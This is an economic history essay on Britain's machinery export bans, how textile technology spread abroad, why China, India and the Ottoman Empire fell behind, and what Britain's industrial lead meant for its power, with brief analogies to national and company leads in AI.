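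The ban on emigration had already ended. In May 1824, according to Hansard, a parliamentary committee reported that many able workers had left despite the law and that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop anyone determined to go. It also found that some British workers abroad were afraid to come home for fear of punishment. The law had therefore helped to keep skilled workers in foreign factories.

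### How the technology got out

Samuel Slater is the best-known emigrant. He had apprenticed in a water-powered cotton spinning mill in England, and he memorized the design before sailing to the United States in 1789. Within a year he had developed the country's first viable cotton spinning mill, according to *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025). Other mills soon opened nearby, and by 1810 Rhode Island and Massachusetts were centres of the American industry.

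Visitors could also learn a lot by looking. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills between 1810 and 1812 and memorized how the power looms worked, so he carried nothing illegal that customs officers could have stopped him for. Back in Massachusetts, he and a skilled mechanic, Paul Moody, built their own version, and their mill at Waltham was running by about 1814.

The French state paid for spies. John Holker, who later had the spinning jenny copied in Normandy, was a Catholic from near Manchester who had fled to France after joining the failed Jacobite rising of 1745. According to *Industrial Revolutions*, the head of the French Bureau of Commerce secretly sent him back to Lancashire in the 1750s. He spent three months collecting cloth samples with his mother's help, and returned with twenty English workers. *On Early Technology Transfer*, published by ERIH, a network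 of industrial heritage sites, says he did such work for the French government for several decades. It presents the British bans as a response to these efforts, though the ban on enticing workers was older than Holker.

People also smuggled models, which were easier to hide than full-size machines. Garmon quotes Henry Wansey, an English cloth manufacturer who visited an American textile factory in 1794 and learned that its machines were "made on the spot from models brought from England and Scotland". In 1840 Tennent saw rooms full of models and original machines at a technical institute in Berlin. The staff told him they got every new improvement as soon as it appeared in Britain. They also had some machines that were better than the British ones, because they could combine two patents that British law kept apart.

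British firms and investors also went abroad, as the Cockerills did in Belgium. A machine works that Tennent visited in Hamburg had an English director and English workmen, tools, models, iron and coal. The export ban encouraged such businesses, because an English inventor could patent a new spinning machine in France but could not legally ship it there. To earn anything from the patent, he had to open a French factory or sell it to a foreigner, along with drawings and probably a smuggled model.

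### Why people mattered more than drawings

A drawing can show the parts of a spinning machine but not how to adjust them when the thread keeps breaking. Know-how that people learn by doing and can't easily write down is called *tacit knowledge*. The American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018) compares it to riding a bicycle.

In 1786 Joseph Smith and Robert Peel, two leading men in the cotton trade, said they could not tell how soon foreigners would get their machines, but they did not fear the competition because they thought Britain's experience in using the machines would keep it ahead. Even in Britain, few people had the necessary skills at first. The engineer William Fairbairn recalled that when cotton mills were new, a Mr Lowe of Nottingham was the only man with enough experience to build their gearing.

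This is why French manufacturers went to so much trouble to hire British workers. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) describes a mill owner in Toulouse who recruited twelve engineers from Britain to build a six-storey, water-powered mill. Afterwards, a firm in Aix hired three of them and another in the Gironde hired a fourth. In Amiens, Jean-Baptiste Morgan brought over English workers every year from 1788 to 1790 to build machines and teach people to use them. The French government paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders before the Revolution.

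The American Economic Association's article says that Britain mostly kept its skilled workers at home. The 1824 committee disagreed, and both may be partly right. Before the French Revolution, the number of British workers in France seems to have been in the hundreds. *Industrial Revolutions* puts it at 15,000 or more by 1830. Peace and the repeal of the emigration ban both came in between, and their effects are hard to separate.

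Even with the right machines and teachers, French mill owners had to work out how to run a factory. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020) studied this process in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, using records of individual French mills. At first, mechanized spinning mills were unproductive on average and their productivity varied widely, partly because nobody knew the best way to lay one out. Productivity rose over the following decades, mainly because the worst mills disappeared and new ones copied better methods. Growth did not follow this pattern in industries where new technology did not require a new kind of workplace.

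Japan later benefited greatly from translated manuals, but by then its firms could also legally buy British machines and hire British engineers. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* suggests that followers should catch up faster once they can buy a machine instead of needing someone like Slater to design and build it.

The two British bans worked against each other. In May 1826, according to Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, machine makers in Manchester told Parliament that foreign agents were in the city recruiting their workmen. The agents had said they would stop if they could buy the machines instead. A foreign customer who hired the workmen could start a machine industry rather than just own a machine.

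### How much the bans delayed followers

Nobody seems to have produced a good estimate of how many years the ban on exporting machinery delayed other countries. Gladstone's figures give a rough idea of the extra cost to foreign manufacturers. He said that they had paid about 50 per cent more than British manufacturers for machines when they had to rely on smuggling, and 20 to 30 per cent more for machines of the same quality once Belgium had its own machine works. Opponents of repeal themselves calculated that machinery made up no more than 5 per cent of the value of the finished goods.

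On these figures, a 50 per cent mark-up on machines added at most 2.5 per cent to the cost of the goods. A follower whose methods improved by 1 per cent a year could make that up in two and a half years. But this counts only the price of machines, not the time it took to find people who could build and run them. Gladstone also had reason to make the cost look small. Tennent described a flax mill in Ghent that had cost £8 per spindle, when better machinery would have cost £4.50 to £5 in Belfast. Part of the difference may have come from the building, which had room for 15,000 spindles but held only 10,000.

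The length of the delays also had little to do with how strict the ban was. Britain banned the export of flax-spinning machines until 1843, yet wet spinning of flax reached the Continent much faster than coke smelting, which relied far less on machines the ban could cover. The comparison is not entirely fair, because wet spinning came later, when Belgium and France had become better at copying. Still, it suggests that fuel, wages and skills usually held followers back more than the ban did.

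### What Napoleon's blockade did for French spinners

Juhász studied a different barrier, which kept British goods out of France. War disrupted trade from 1803, and Napoleon banned British goods from the Continent in 1806. His army could keep the northern coast closed much of the time, but the British navy controlled the Mediterranean, and Spain rose against him in 1808. British yarn therefore went south and entered France over land. Spinners in northern France thus had much more protection from British competition than those in the south, for reasons that had nothing to do with cotton.

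To measure the protection, Juhász used shipping records to find the cheapest route from London to each French department, or administrative district, before and during the wars. She counted a kilometre at sea as 0.15 kilometres on land, because sea transport was much cheaper. By this measure, the average distance rose from 379 kilometres to 1,055. She then compared the rise in each department with the change in its number of mechanical cotton spindles between 1803 and 1812.

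Departments with more protection added many more spindles. Juhász's estimate implies that a department at the 75th percentile for the rise in distance would have added more spindles than one at the 25th percentile, by about as many as the average department had in 1812.

The effect lasted long after the blockade. Each extra spindle in 1812 led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Thirty years later, firms in the protected areas also produced more per worker. Industrial output per person was higher there too, but *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) finds that this advantage did not last beyond the second half of the nineteenth century.

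These results compare parts of France with one another, so they may overstate how much the blockade helped the country as a whole. Cotton spinning declined in regions further south, and some of the north's gain may have come at their expense. France also kept tariffs on British cotton after the war, so the northern mills' survival does not prove that they could have competed without help. Juhász's best evidence that they could is that French cotton exports grew after 1815, and grew faster than Britain's.

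The study cannot measure the effect of Britain's ban on exporting machines, because the ban applied to all of France. But it suggests that cheap British yarn was a serious obstacle in itself. When the blockade began, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London. Mill owners who had to compete with British prices could go bankrupt before they had learned the trade. Competition from British yarn may have held French spinners back at least as much as the ban on machine exports did.

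### Who in Britain wanted to sell

The bans set two groups of British businessmen against each other. Machine makers wanted to sell to anyone who would pay. In the 1826 petition, they said they had £20,000 of foreign orders they could not fill, and that their workmen were going hungry. Textile manufacturers wanted to be the only people with the best machines. Hansard records an 1825 petition from Nottingham, a lace and stocking town, that described the "immense advantages" of having the machines to themselves.

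Manufacturers worried that one sale would lead to many copies. They pointed out that Scottish spinners had bought all their first machines from Lancashire but soon learned to make their own. Hindley supposed that a cotton mill with £60,000 worth of machinery brought in about £60,000 a year in wages and profits. Britain would then earn the money only once by selling the machinery, but every year by keeping it and selling the cloth.

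By 1841 foreigners had several other ways to get machines, which weakened this argument. Gladstone reported that Belgium had exported £69,000 worth of machinery in 1834 and had averaged £146,000 a year over the last five years. An Italian buyer had told him that he ordered from Belgium instead of Britain because of the ban. The ban had also been protecting Britain's rivals in machine making. After Britain relaxed its rules, Zurich stopped making cotton machinery because local makers could not compete with Lancashire, and Belgian machine makers complained of the same thing.

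By then, most cotton manufacturers no longer opposed repeal. The free-trade MP Richard Cobden said that a few years earlier they would have opposed it "as one man". Now they could see that their rivals already had the machines, and many cared more about the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain and raised the price of their workers' food. Hindley said he would support the bill if the government repealed the Corn Laws first. Flax spinners in the north of Ireland still wanted a delay because France had recently restricted imports of their yarn.

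The Commons voted for the bill by 96 to 18 on 10 August 1843. Two days later, The Spectator reported that the government had dropped it as a separate measure and would add its provisions to another bill. The provisions became law the same year.

The machine makers behaved as Christiano and Davidson expect sellers to, because any loss from foreign competition fell mostly on other people. An AI company that uses its own models for research would strengthen its own rivals by selling them. It could keep its best model to itself, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, without having to outvote a separate group of sellers. A country that wanted to hoard AI would be more like Britain, because its chipmakers and competing developers would all have something to sell.

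## Why Qing China, the Ottoman Empire and India did not catch up

Britain's industrial lead over China, India and the Ottoman Empire lasted more than a century. Historians compare Belgium, France, Germany, the United States and Japan with Britain because those countries industrialized. Judging how long a lead lasts from them alone makes catching up look normal, because it leaves out the cases in which the lead lasted longest.

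The widening gap between north-western Europe and most of the world is known as the *Great Divergence*, a name the historian Kenneth Pomeranz popularized with his 2000 book of that title. The table shows the gap using Bairoch's index of industrial output per person, which Macmillan reprints. The last three columns divide Britain's figure by each country's.

| | Index, 1750 | Index, 1913 | Ratio, 1750 | Ratio, 1860 | Ratio, 1913 |
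|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 32 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Italy | 8 | 26 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Russia | 6 | 20 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| China | 8 | 3 | 1.3 | 16 | 38 |
| India | 7 | 2 | 1.4 | 21 | 58 |

Austria-Hungary, Italy and Russia gained on Britain after 1860, but China and India kept falling behind. Of the nine other countries Macmillan lists, only Belgium, France, Germany and the United States had at least half of Britain's industrial output per person in 1913. China and India together had about two-fifths of the world's people.

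The Indian ratio is very approximate because Bairoch's figures are whole numbers. An Indian index of 2 could stand for anything from 1.5 to 2.5, so the ratio could be anywhere from 46 to 77. The table also can't show how many years China and India were behind Britain, because it starts in 1750, when Britain's index was already 10.

### Less industry without lower incomes

China's population roughly doubled between 1750 and 1913, so when its industrial output per person fell from 8 to 3, its total industrial output fell by only about a quarter. Even a fall in industrial output per person doesn't have to make a country poorer. Suppose a village makes its own cloth, worth 100 rupees a year, and imports then cut the price of the same cloth to 50 rupees. If the weavers can grow 70 rupees' worth of cotton instead, the village can buy all its cloth and have 20 rupees left over, so it is richer despite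 losing its industry. But if the weavers can't get land and earn only 40 rupees as labourers, the village is worse off.

Indian incomes and Indian industry moved separately. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta estimate in *India and the great divergence* that Indian GDP per person declined during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and then stabilized in the nineteenth. Ideas for India's *Falling Behind: India Under Colonial Rule* notes that the decline coincided with a boom in textile exports. Incomes stopped falling in the nineteenth century, when India lost much of its textile industry.

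India still fell far behind Britain, from over 60 per cent of British GDP per person in 1600 to less than 15 per cent in 1871. Britain's lead in 1871 was about 7 to 1 in GDP per person and, interpolating from Bairoch's index, about 30 to 1 in industrial output. Stable incomes also don't prove that losing industry was harmless, because India might have grown richer if it had kept more of it.

### How India lost its cloth trade

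In the early eighteenth century India was the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth, but it later lost this position to Britain, where labour was far more expensive. Broadberry and Gupta's *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence* finds that an unskilled Indian labourer in 1600 earned little more than 20 per cent of the English wage at the prevailing exchange rate. Broadberry and colleagues put British money wages at five or six times the Indian level when cotton spinning was moving into factories. British manufacturers could not afford to make cloth by Indian methods, so they had a strong reason to look for labour-saving machines.

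The labour cost of a piece of cloth depends on both the wage and how much each worker makes. If *w* is the wage, *a* is output per worker, and the subscripts stand for Britain and India, British cloth costs less in labour when

$$\frac{a_B}{a_I} > \frac{w_B}{w_I}$$

British wages were five times as high as Indian wages, so a British worker had to produce more than five times as much as an Indian one to undercut them on labour costs. British spinners had passed that point by 1780. Harold Catling, who wrote a history of the spinning mule, estimated that an Indian hand spinner needed 50,000 hours to process 100 pounds of cotton. A British worker with a mule needed about 2,000 hours in 1780 and 300 in the mid-1790s.

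Britain took longer to overtake India in cloth than in yarn. British weavers still worked by hand, and the boom in spinning pushed up both their earnings and the price of raw cotton. Britain exported more cotton cloth than it imported by the early 1790s, but it pulled clearly ahead of India in the West African market only after the Napoleonic Wars. Transport costs protected Indian producers in their home market until the 1860s. Broadberry and Gupta cite an estimate that Britain's share of the Indian market rose from 10 per cent in 1850 to 60 per cent in the early 1880s.

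Parliament had also tried to keep Indian cloth out of Britain. It banned imports of printed calicoes in 1701 and, in 1721, white cottons that weren't for re-export. Broadberry and Gupta think these laws made little difference overall, because traders got round them and India kept sending 600,000 to 800,000 pieces a year to Britain. Some of that cloth would have been for re-export, though, so the figures don't show how much got past the ban. After the wars with France began in 1793, Britain raised duties on Indian cloth, in some cases to more than 70 per cent.

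Historians still disagree about how far India deindustrialized, and when. *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2008) places the worst of it between about 1750 and 1860 and considers causes inside India as well as British competition. As the Mughal Empire broke up and droughts became more common, food became more expensive. Weavers then needed higher wages, which made their cloth less competitive even before British machines had much effect. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta find a small fall in total industrial output in the first three decades of the 1800s, while Bairoch's index stays at 6 in those decades and then halves by 1860.

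Part of the dispute is about which workers lost. The economic historian Morris D. Morris argued in 1963 that cheap machine-made yarn helped Indian handloom weavers by lowering their costs. He may have been too optimistic, but many weavers stayed in business, while hand spinning largely disappeared. *Why Was India Able to Beat Britain At Jute But Not Cotton* (Nagar 2026) reports that India still had around two million handloom weavers between the world wars, who supplied about a third of the cloth market by length.

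### Why Bombay did not overtake Lancashire

India also built modern factories. Bombay's first cotton mill dates from the 1850s, and by 1914 Indian mills employed about 260,000 people. But India's population was around 300 million, so even a large industry did little to raise output per person.

Nagar compares Bombay's cotton mills with Lancashire's, and Calcutta's jute mills with those of Dundee in Scotland. Jute is a coarse plant fibre used for sacks. In both industries India grew the raw material and paid much lower wages, and its capital costs were only slightly higher. Calcutta's mills outcompeted Dundee's, but until Indian mills got tariff protection, Bombay's could not dominate even their home market, except in coarse yarn for handloom weavers.

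Nagar traces the difference to how many workers each machine needed. After adjusting for product quality, he finds that British and Indian machines made similar amounts per hour. But an Indian spinning mill employed 3.9 times as many workers per spindle as a British one. British cotton wages were about 4.5 times as high, so labour cost only about 15 per cent more per spindle in Britain. A Calcutta jute mill needed only 1.6 times as many workers per loom as a Dundee mill, so it kept much more of the benefit of low wages.

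Researchers have long disagreed about why Bombay's mills needed so many workers. Cheap labour may have made it sensible to use more of them, but Nagar calculates that this can't explain the whole difference. He also doubts that managers were to blame, because if they were, a mill could have made large extra profits for decades by employing fewer workers. He favours Gregory Clark's explanation, that Indian workers worked less intensively.

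Indian managers do seem to have missed at least one large saving, which weakens Nagar's case against bad management as an explanation. He notes that Indian cotton mills did not run double shifts on any scale until the 1930s, although the Osaka Spinning Mill had saved a great deal on machinery this way since the 1880s. He takes this as a sign that Indian labour was not really cheap, but double shifts save on machinery even when labour is expensive.

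Colonial policy did not help India's cotton mills. Under pressure from Lancashire, the government of India abolished its duties on cotton imports in 1882. It taxed imported cloth again in the 1890s to raise money, but from 1896 it taxed cloth from Indian mills at the same 3.5 per cent rate, so the mills gained no protection. It did not suspend the tax on Indian cloth until 1925.

The government did support railways by guaranteeing investors a return of about 5 per cent, and by 1913 India had one of the world's largest networks. The railways bought nearly all their locomotives from Britain, so they helped local engineering much less than railways in Belgium or Germany did. But Dave Donaldson's *Railroads of the Raj* (2018) finds that the arrival of a railway raised a district's real farm income by about 16 per cent.

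Nagar sees little credible evidence that the colonial state blocked industrialization "at all". That is hard to reconcile with the 1896 tax or with his own observation that Bombay won its home market only with protection. But tariffs alone would not have brought India close to Britain. Imports supplied about half of India's cloth just before the First World War. If Indian producers had made all of it, their cloth output would have doubled, and India's total industrial output would have at most doubled. That would have put India at no more than 4 on Bairoch's index in 1913, against Britain's 115. This estimate leaves out new industries that a larger textile industry might have encouraged, such as machine making, but they would have had to be enormous to close the gap.

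### Coal, taxes and civil war in China

Pomeranz argues that around 1750 the Yangzi delta, China's richest region, was about as prosperous as England. In his account, Britain then pulled ahead largely because it was lucky enough to have coal close to its towns and workshops, and to be able to import cotton and sugar from the Americas instead of using its own land to grow substitutes. China's largest coalfields were in the north-west, hundreds of kilometres from the delta. The mines there also tended to be dry, so their owners had less use for steam pumps than British owners, whose mines kept flooding.

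His critics think the delta was already behind. In a 2011 study, Robert Allen and several colleagues compared wages and found that labourers in eighteenth-century Beijing, Canton and Suzhou lived about as well as those in poorer parts of Europe, such as Milan, and much worse than those in London. More recent estimates also show Chinese GDP per person falling during the eighteenth century as the population grew.

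Coal and colonies explain why Britain industrialized first better than they explain why China did not follow. Switzerland had almost no coal and no colonies, yet Broadberry and colleagues list it as one of only four European countries where industry produced over 30 per cent of GDP around 1870. China also had coal outside the north-west. The Kaiping mine, near the port of Tianjin, opened in the late 1870s with Western machinery and soon supplied Chinese steamships.

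The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, had little money to spend on industry. In 1712 the Kangxi emperor promised never to raise the quotas for the tax on adult men, and his successors kept land taxes low too. The population more than doubled over the next century and a half while revenue grew much more slowly, so the dynasty collected far less tax per person than Meiji Japan. The historian Tuan-Hwee Sng suggests that this was partly because the empire was so large. Emperors could not watch distant officials closely, so they kept taxes low for fear that extortion by officials would drive the peasants to revolt.

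The dynasty still faced a revolt, the Taiping war of 1850 to 1864, which killed at least 20 million people and devastated the Yangzi delta. Provincial leaders raised armies and new taxes on trade to defeat the rebels. They kept much of that power afterwards, so the central government had less control over any national programme.

In the early 1860s, several of these leaders started the Self-Strengthening Movement, an attempt to adopt Western weapons and industry while keeping China's political system. The Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai made guns and ships from 1865, and French engineers helped build a navy yard at Fuzhou. Later projects included a steamship company, coal mines, telegraphs and a cotton mill.

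Many of the projects suffered from official control. Merchants supplied money for the steamship company and the cotton mill, but officials supervised both businesses and granted monopolies. In 1882 the Shanghai Cotton Cloth Mill received a ten-year monopoly that kept Chinese competitors out of the city, but the mill did not open until 1890. In Japan, by contrast, the success of the Osaka mill brought rivals into cotton spinning within a few years.

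The governor-general Zhang Zhidong ordered a steelworks for Hanyang from Britain in about 1890 without first testing the ore it would use. The ore was rich in phosphorus, which the Bessemer converters could not remove, so the steel was brittle. The problem lasted until different furnaces were installed more than ten years later. Japan's Yawata steelworks overcame its early problems in about three years.

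China was short of technical knowledge too. The Jiangnan Arsenal's translation department published fewer than 200 foreign works in about forty years, far fewer than the number of technical books available to Japanese readers by 1890.

Foreign powers made all this harder. The treaties that followed the First Opium War fixed most of China's import duties at about 5 per cent, and a French squadron damaged the Fuzhou yard in 1884. After China lost its war with Japan in 1895, it had to pay an indemnity worth more than two years of the central government's revenue. But by then the Self-Strengthening Movement had been running for over thirty years with modest results.

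### The Ottoman treaty and Egypt's factories

In 1838 the Ottoman Empire signed a commercial treaty with Britain, usually called the Treaty of Balta Liman. It abolished state monopolies and set total duties of 5 per cent on imports and 12 per cent on exports. Foreign merchants no longer had to pay the empire's internal customs duties, but Ottoman merchants still did, so they could pay more than foreigners to move goods between provinces.

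The main effect of this treaty was to stop the Ottoman government from protecting industry later, at least without Britain's consent. It did not open a protected market, because earlier agreements with European countries had already held import duties at about 3 per cent, and British cloth was already selling there before 1838. Many writers still blame the treaty for the decline of Ottoman crafts. By one estimate, imports rose from about 3 per cent of the empire's supply of cotton textiles in the 1820s to more than 60 per cent in the 1870s.

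Ottoman manufacturing also largely adapted rather than disappeared. The historian Donald Quataert has shown that many weavers, like those in India, switched to cheap imported yarn and kept working, and that carpet making and silk reeling grew to supply export markets.

In the 1840s the Ottoman government set up its own ironworks and textile mills around Istanbul with European machines, managers and skilled workers, mainly to supply the army and the court. Most failed within about ten years. In 1854, during the Crimean War, the government began to borrow abroad, and by the mid-1870s interest and repayments took more than half of its revenue. It defaulted in 1875. From 1881 an organization run by its creditors collected several of its taxes, which left even less money for industry.

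The Ottoman Empire's most ambitious industrial programme was in Egypt, where Muhammad Ali ruled as governor from 1805 to 1848, largely independently of the sultan. He made farmers sell their cotton to the state at low fixed prices, sold it abroad for much more, and spent part of the profit on factories. By the 1830s Egypt had about 30 cotton mills, along with arsenals, a shipyard and sugar refineries. The historian Jean Batou estimates that the mills had around 400,000 spindles, which would have made Egypt one of the world's larger cotton spinners relative to its population.

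Muhammad Ali also conquered Syria and twice defeated the sultan's army. In 1840 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia intervened to force him out of Syria. The settlement of 1841 let his family keep Egypt but cut his army to 18,000 men and made him apply the 1838 treaty. The army had been his factories' largest customer, and the treaty ended the monopolies that had paid for them. Most of the factories closed over the following years.

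The historian Afaf Lutfi al-Sayyid Marsot holds the European powers, especially Britain, largely responsible for the failure of Egypt's factories. Others point out that the factories were already in trouble. Egypt had no coal, so oxen drove most of the machines. Sand and poor maintenance wore the machines out, and many of the workers were conscripts who ran away when they could. Some mills had closed before 1840. Egyptians also had very few technical books in Arabic. European intervention ended the experiment, but nobody can know whether the factories would otherwise have become profitable.

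### Which causes mattered most

These explanations amount to three claims: the technology was not profitable outside Europe, governments could not organize its adoption, and Britain and other leading countries prevented its adoption.

Low wages are a good reason why nobody in India or China would have bought the first spinning machines, which were expensive and often broke down, but this reason holds only for the early machines. By the mid-1790s a spinning mule saved well over 99 per cent of the labour of hand spinning, which would have been worth a great deal even at a fifth of the British wage. Mills became profitable later in Asia because buyers there also had to pay for imported machines, fuel and foreign mechanics, but it can't have been much later than the 1850s, when Bombay's mills began to succeed. After that, something other than low wages must have kept a country from adopting the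 machines.

Comparing China with Japan suggests that government was a large part of why China did not catch up. Both countries had low wages and treaties that limited their tariffs. Japan had a stronger tax system and a central government that paid for teachers and translations and sold off its failing factories. China had a civil war and relied on a few determined governors. The comparison isn't perfect, since Japan was smaller and easier to govern, and never had to pay large indemnities.

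India did not catch up even though it had a strong government. The colonial state kept order, enforced contracts and built railways, but its officials had little interest in promoting Indian industry or educating Indians. At the 1911 census, only about 6 per cent of the population could read and write. Because Britain ran India's government, it is partly a matter of definition whether that government failed to organize the adoption of industrial technology or Britain prevented it.

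The clearest cases of Britain deliberately preventing industrialization are Egypt in 1841 and the colonial government's tax on Indian mills. Deliberate prevention is a weaker explanation for why countries in general did not catch up. Japan industrialized under a tariff treaty much like China's, while the independent countries of Latin America had some of the highest tariffs in the world in the late nineteenth century and did not catch up. Britain could make it harder for a weak country to industrialize, but most countries it left alone also stayed far behind.

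Governments' failure to organize adoption therefore seems the most important of the three after about 1850, though foreign control was part of the reason for it in India and, increasingly, in the Ottoman Empire and China. This weakens the hope that a lead will disappear by itself. By the second half of the century anyone could legally buy British machines, but most of the world still did not catch up.

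### Will AI bring a second Great Divergence?

In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the President of the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The paper asks whether AI will make the leading countries pull away from the rest again if it changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It compares countries on investment, performance and use, and generally finds the United States first, China second and the European Union third, but it does not give a forecast.

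The American lead is largest in equipment and money. The United States had about 74 per cent of the world's computing capacity for AI in May 2025, though the data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, but China relies more on public money, which one estimate puts at $56 billion for 2025.

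The lead is much smaller in the quality of the models. The Council cites a Microsoft report that found only seven countries with a model among the world's top 200. The best model from Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, was 11 months behind the best American one. This gap is between the leader and a few successful followers, like the gap between Britain and Belgium or Germany, and it leaves out every country with no model in the top 200.

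AI use is spread more widely. The United States accounts for only 19 per cent of visits to ChatGPT, and middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent, although they have roughly 9 per cent of the world's people. The Council attributes such differences to electricity, data centres, internet access, language and digital skills. A country can use a technology heavily without making it, as India did when it bought half of its cloth from Britain.

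The paper also has a political purpose. It presents American dominance in AI as a goal, and its last part describes how the Trump administration's policies are meant to achieve it, so it includes little about what poorer countries could do. It leaves out AGI, on the grounds that AI able to do every human task would lead to a very different world, so its comparison doesn't cover the kind of AI that Kokotajlo and Davidson have in mind.

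A study by Cristian Alonso and colleagues, which the Council cites, estimates that AI could raise American GDP by 4.7 to 19.5 per cent in the long run, depending on whether it mostly replaces skilled or unskilled workers. The gain is largest when AI replaces unskilled workers, and that is also when the gap between rich and poor countries would widen. Cheap labour is one of the main things poor countries have to offer, and it would be worth less, just as the labour of India's hand spinners lost value when British mills could spin the same yarn in a fraction of the time.

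## How much military and economic power the lead gave Britain

In the nineteenth century Britain governed India, beat China with a few thousand men and had by far the largest navy in the world, but it never ruled France, Germany or the United States. People disagree about whether it held a decisive strategic advantage at its peak, or could have gained one. Kokotajlo thinks a state 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world, and that none did because a few countries were always near the front and "kept each other in check". Others think Britain was never strong enough, or that it preferred to trade.

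### Less than a quarter of the world's manufacturing

Bairoch also estimated each country's share of world manufacturing. The historian Paul Kennedy used these figures in a 1987 book, and the blogger kwharbaugh reproduces them in *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (2005). In the table, the "five powers" are France, Germany, Russia, Austria-Hungary and Italy, and the last column divides Britain's share by theirs.

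| Year | Britain | Five powers | United States | Britain relative to the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 4.3% | 19.0% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 1830 | 9.5% | 19.8% | 2.4% | 48% |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 26.5% | 7.2% | 75% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 30.8% | 14.7% | 74% |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 36.0% | 23.6% | 51% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | About 36% | 32.0% | 38% |

In 1860 Britain had about 2 per cent of the world's people but made as much as France, Russia and the German states put together. But the five powers together made a third more than Britain.

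kwharbaugh finds it hard to believe that Britain's share doubled between 1830 and 1860, and suspects that the later figure includes Indian output. But India has its own row in Bairoch's table, and his index of British industrial output per person rose about two and a half times in those years, so the doubling is consistent with his other figures. Rogers State University's *World Capitalism* gives Britain a larger share, 32 per cent in 1870, falling to 14 per cent just before the First World War. The difference probably comes from how much of Asia's handwork each series counts. On either series Britain was well short of half, and its share of world GDP was only about 9 per cent in 1870.

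Britain's lead was much larger in a few industries. The Modern History Sourcebook, a Fordham University collection, gives average yearly coal output in millions of tonnes.

| | Britain | France, Germany, Austria, Belgium and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1860–64 | 86 | 45 |
| 1880–84 | 159 | 124 |
| 1900–04 | 230 | 270 |

Britain dominated iron too, but its lead in ships lasted longest. Lenin copied out figures on this during the First World War, and the Marxists Internet Archive has published them. British yards built 3.7 times as much tonnage a year as German ones between 1898 and 1904, and still 3.6 times as much in 1913, long after Germany had overtaken Britain in steel. Just before the war, Britain owned about 40 per cent of the world's steamship tonnage and a similar share of all foreign investment.

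### What ships, loans and cables let Britain compel

Britain could use its navy to stop foreign ships. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize and burn slave ships, and Brazil outlawed the slave trade within months. The United States, however, refused until 1862 to let British officers search ships flying its flag, and Britain did not force it to agree.

Coal gave Britain some power over other navies, because steamships had to refuel and Britain owned many of the best coaling ports. When Russia sent its Baltic fleet to fight Japan in 1904, Britain was Japan's ally and would not let the fleet refuel in its ports. The fleet got its coal from German merchant ships instead and still reached East Asia.

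Loans also gave Britain the most power over weak states. An open textbook from the City University of New York describes how European powers and the United States used warships to take over customs houses in Latin America and collect unpaid debts. Egypt's debts gave British and French officials control of its finances in the 1870s, and Britain occupied the country in 1882. But eight American states defaulted in the early 1840s without losing control of their finances. Many of their creditors were British, and they could do little except refuse to lend more.

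Britain came closest to a monopoly in submarine telegraph cables. Headrick and Griset (2001), in *Submarine Telegraph Cables*, attribute this near-monopoly to Britain's more advanced industry, richer capital market, merchant fleet and colonies. In 1896, according to ZME Science, British companies owned 24 of the world's 30 cable-laying ships. Rivals therefore had trouble laying or repairing cables without British help.

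The blogger aashishreddy presents Britain's telegraph cables as a close parallel to AI, because both need huge investment and become more attractive as more people use them. Britain built the All-Red Line, a chain of cables that landed mainly on its own territory. When war began in August 1914, Britain cut Germany's cables within hours and pushed German messages onto routes it could monitor. In 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The telegram's publication helped bring the Americans into the war.

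Control of the cables gave Britain real power over another great power, but only while there was no good substitute. France and Germany began laying more cables of their own around 1900, once they saw the danger of relying on Britain's, and radio later offered another way to send messages. By 1921, according to Encyclopedia Britannica's *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*, British companies owned about 130,000 of the world's 298,000 nautical miles of cable, or 44 per cent. Cutting Germany's cables also didn't win the First World War, which lasted another four years.

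### The First Opium War

China is the best example of what Britain could do to a country without modern industry. British merchants sold Indian opium in China illegally, and in 1839 the Chinese official Lin Zexu confiscated and destroyed their stocks. Britain sent a fleet to demand compensation and better terms of trade.

By Bairoch's figures, China's share of world manufacturing in 1840 was about twice Britain's. But China made its goods mostly by hand, and this output was of little use against British warships.

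According to the history site MIT Visualizing Cultures, the British fleet that arrived in China in June 1840 had 16 warships with 540 guns, four armed steamers, 28 transport and troop ships, and about 4,000 fighting men. Reinforcements later raised the force to about 12,000 men, many of them Indian. China had more than 200,000 soldiers, but they were spread along a long coast, and the British could choose where to land. At Chinkiang, the last major battle, about 7,000 British troops attacked a city with some 3,000 defenders.

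The *Nemesis*, a steamship built almost entirely of iron, arrived in November 1840. It needed only six feet of water when fully loaded, so it could go up rivers and into shallow bays. Steam power also let it move against wind and tide. In its first battle, in January 1841, it landed 600 Indian soldiers, shelled the forts guarding the route to Canton, and blew up a war junk with a rocket. Steamers also towed the big sailing warships close enough to fire on Chinese forts.

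An 1847 report to the British government put British combat losses for the whole war at 69 killed and 451 wounded. It estimated Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000, or more than 30 for each British casualty. Disease was a much greater danger to the British than the Chinese army was. In the second half of 1840 alone, 448 men died in hospital.

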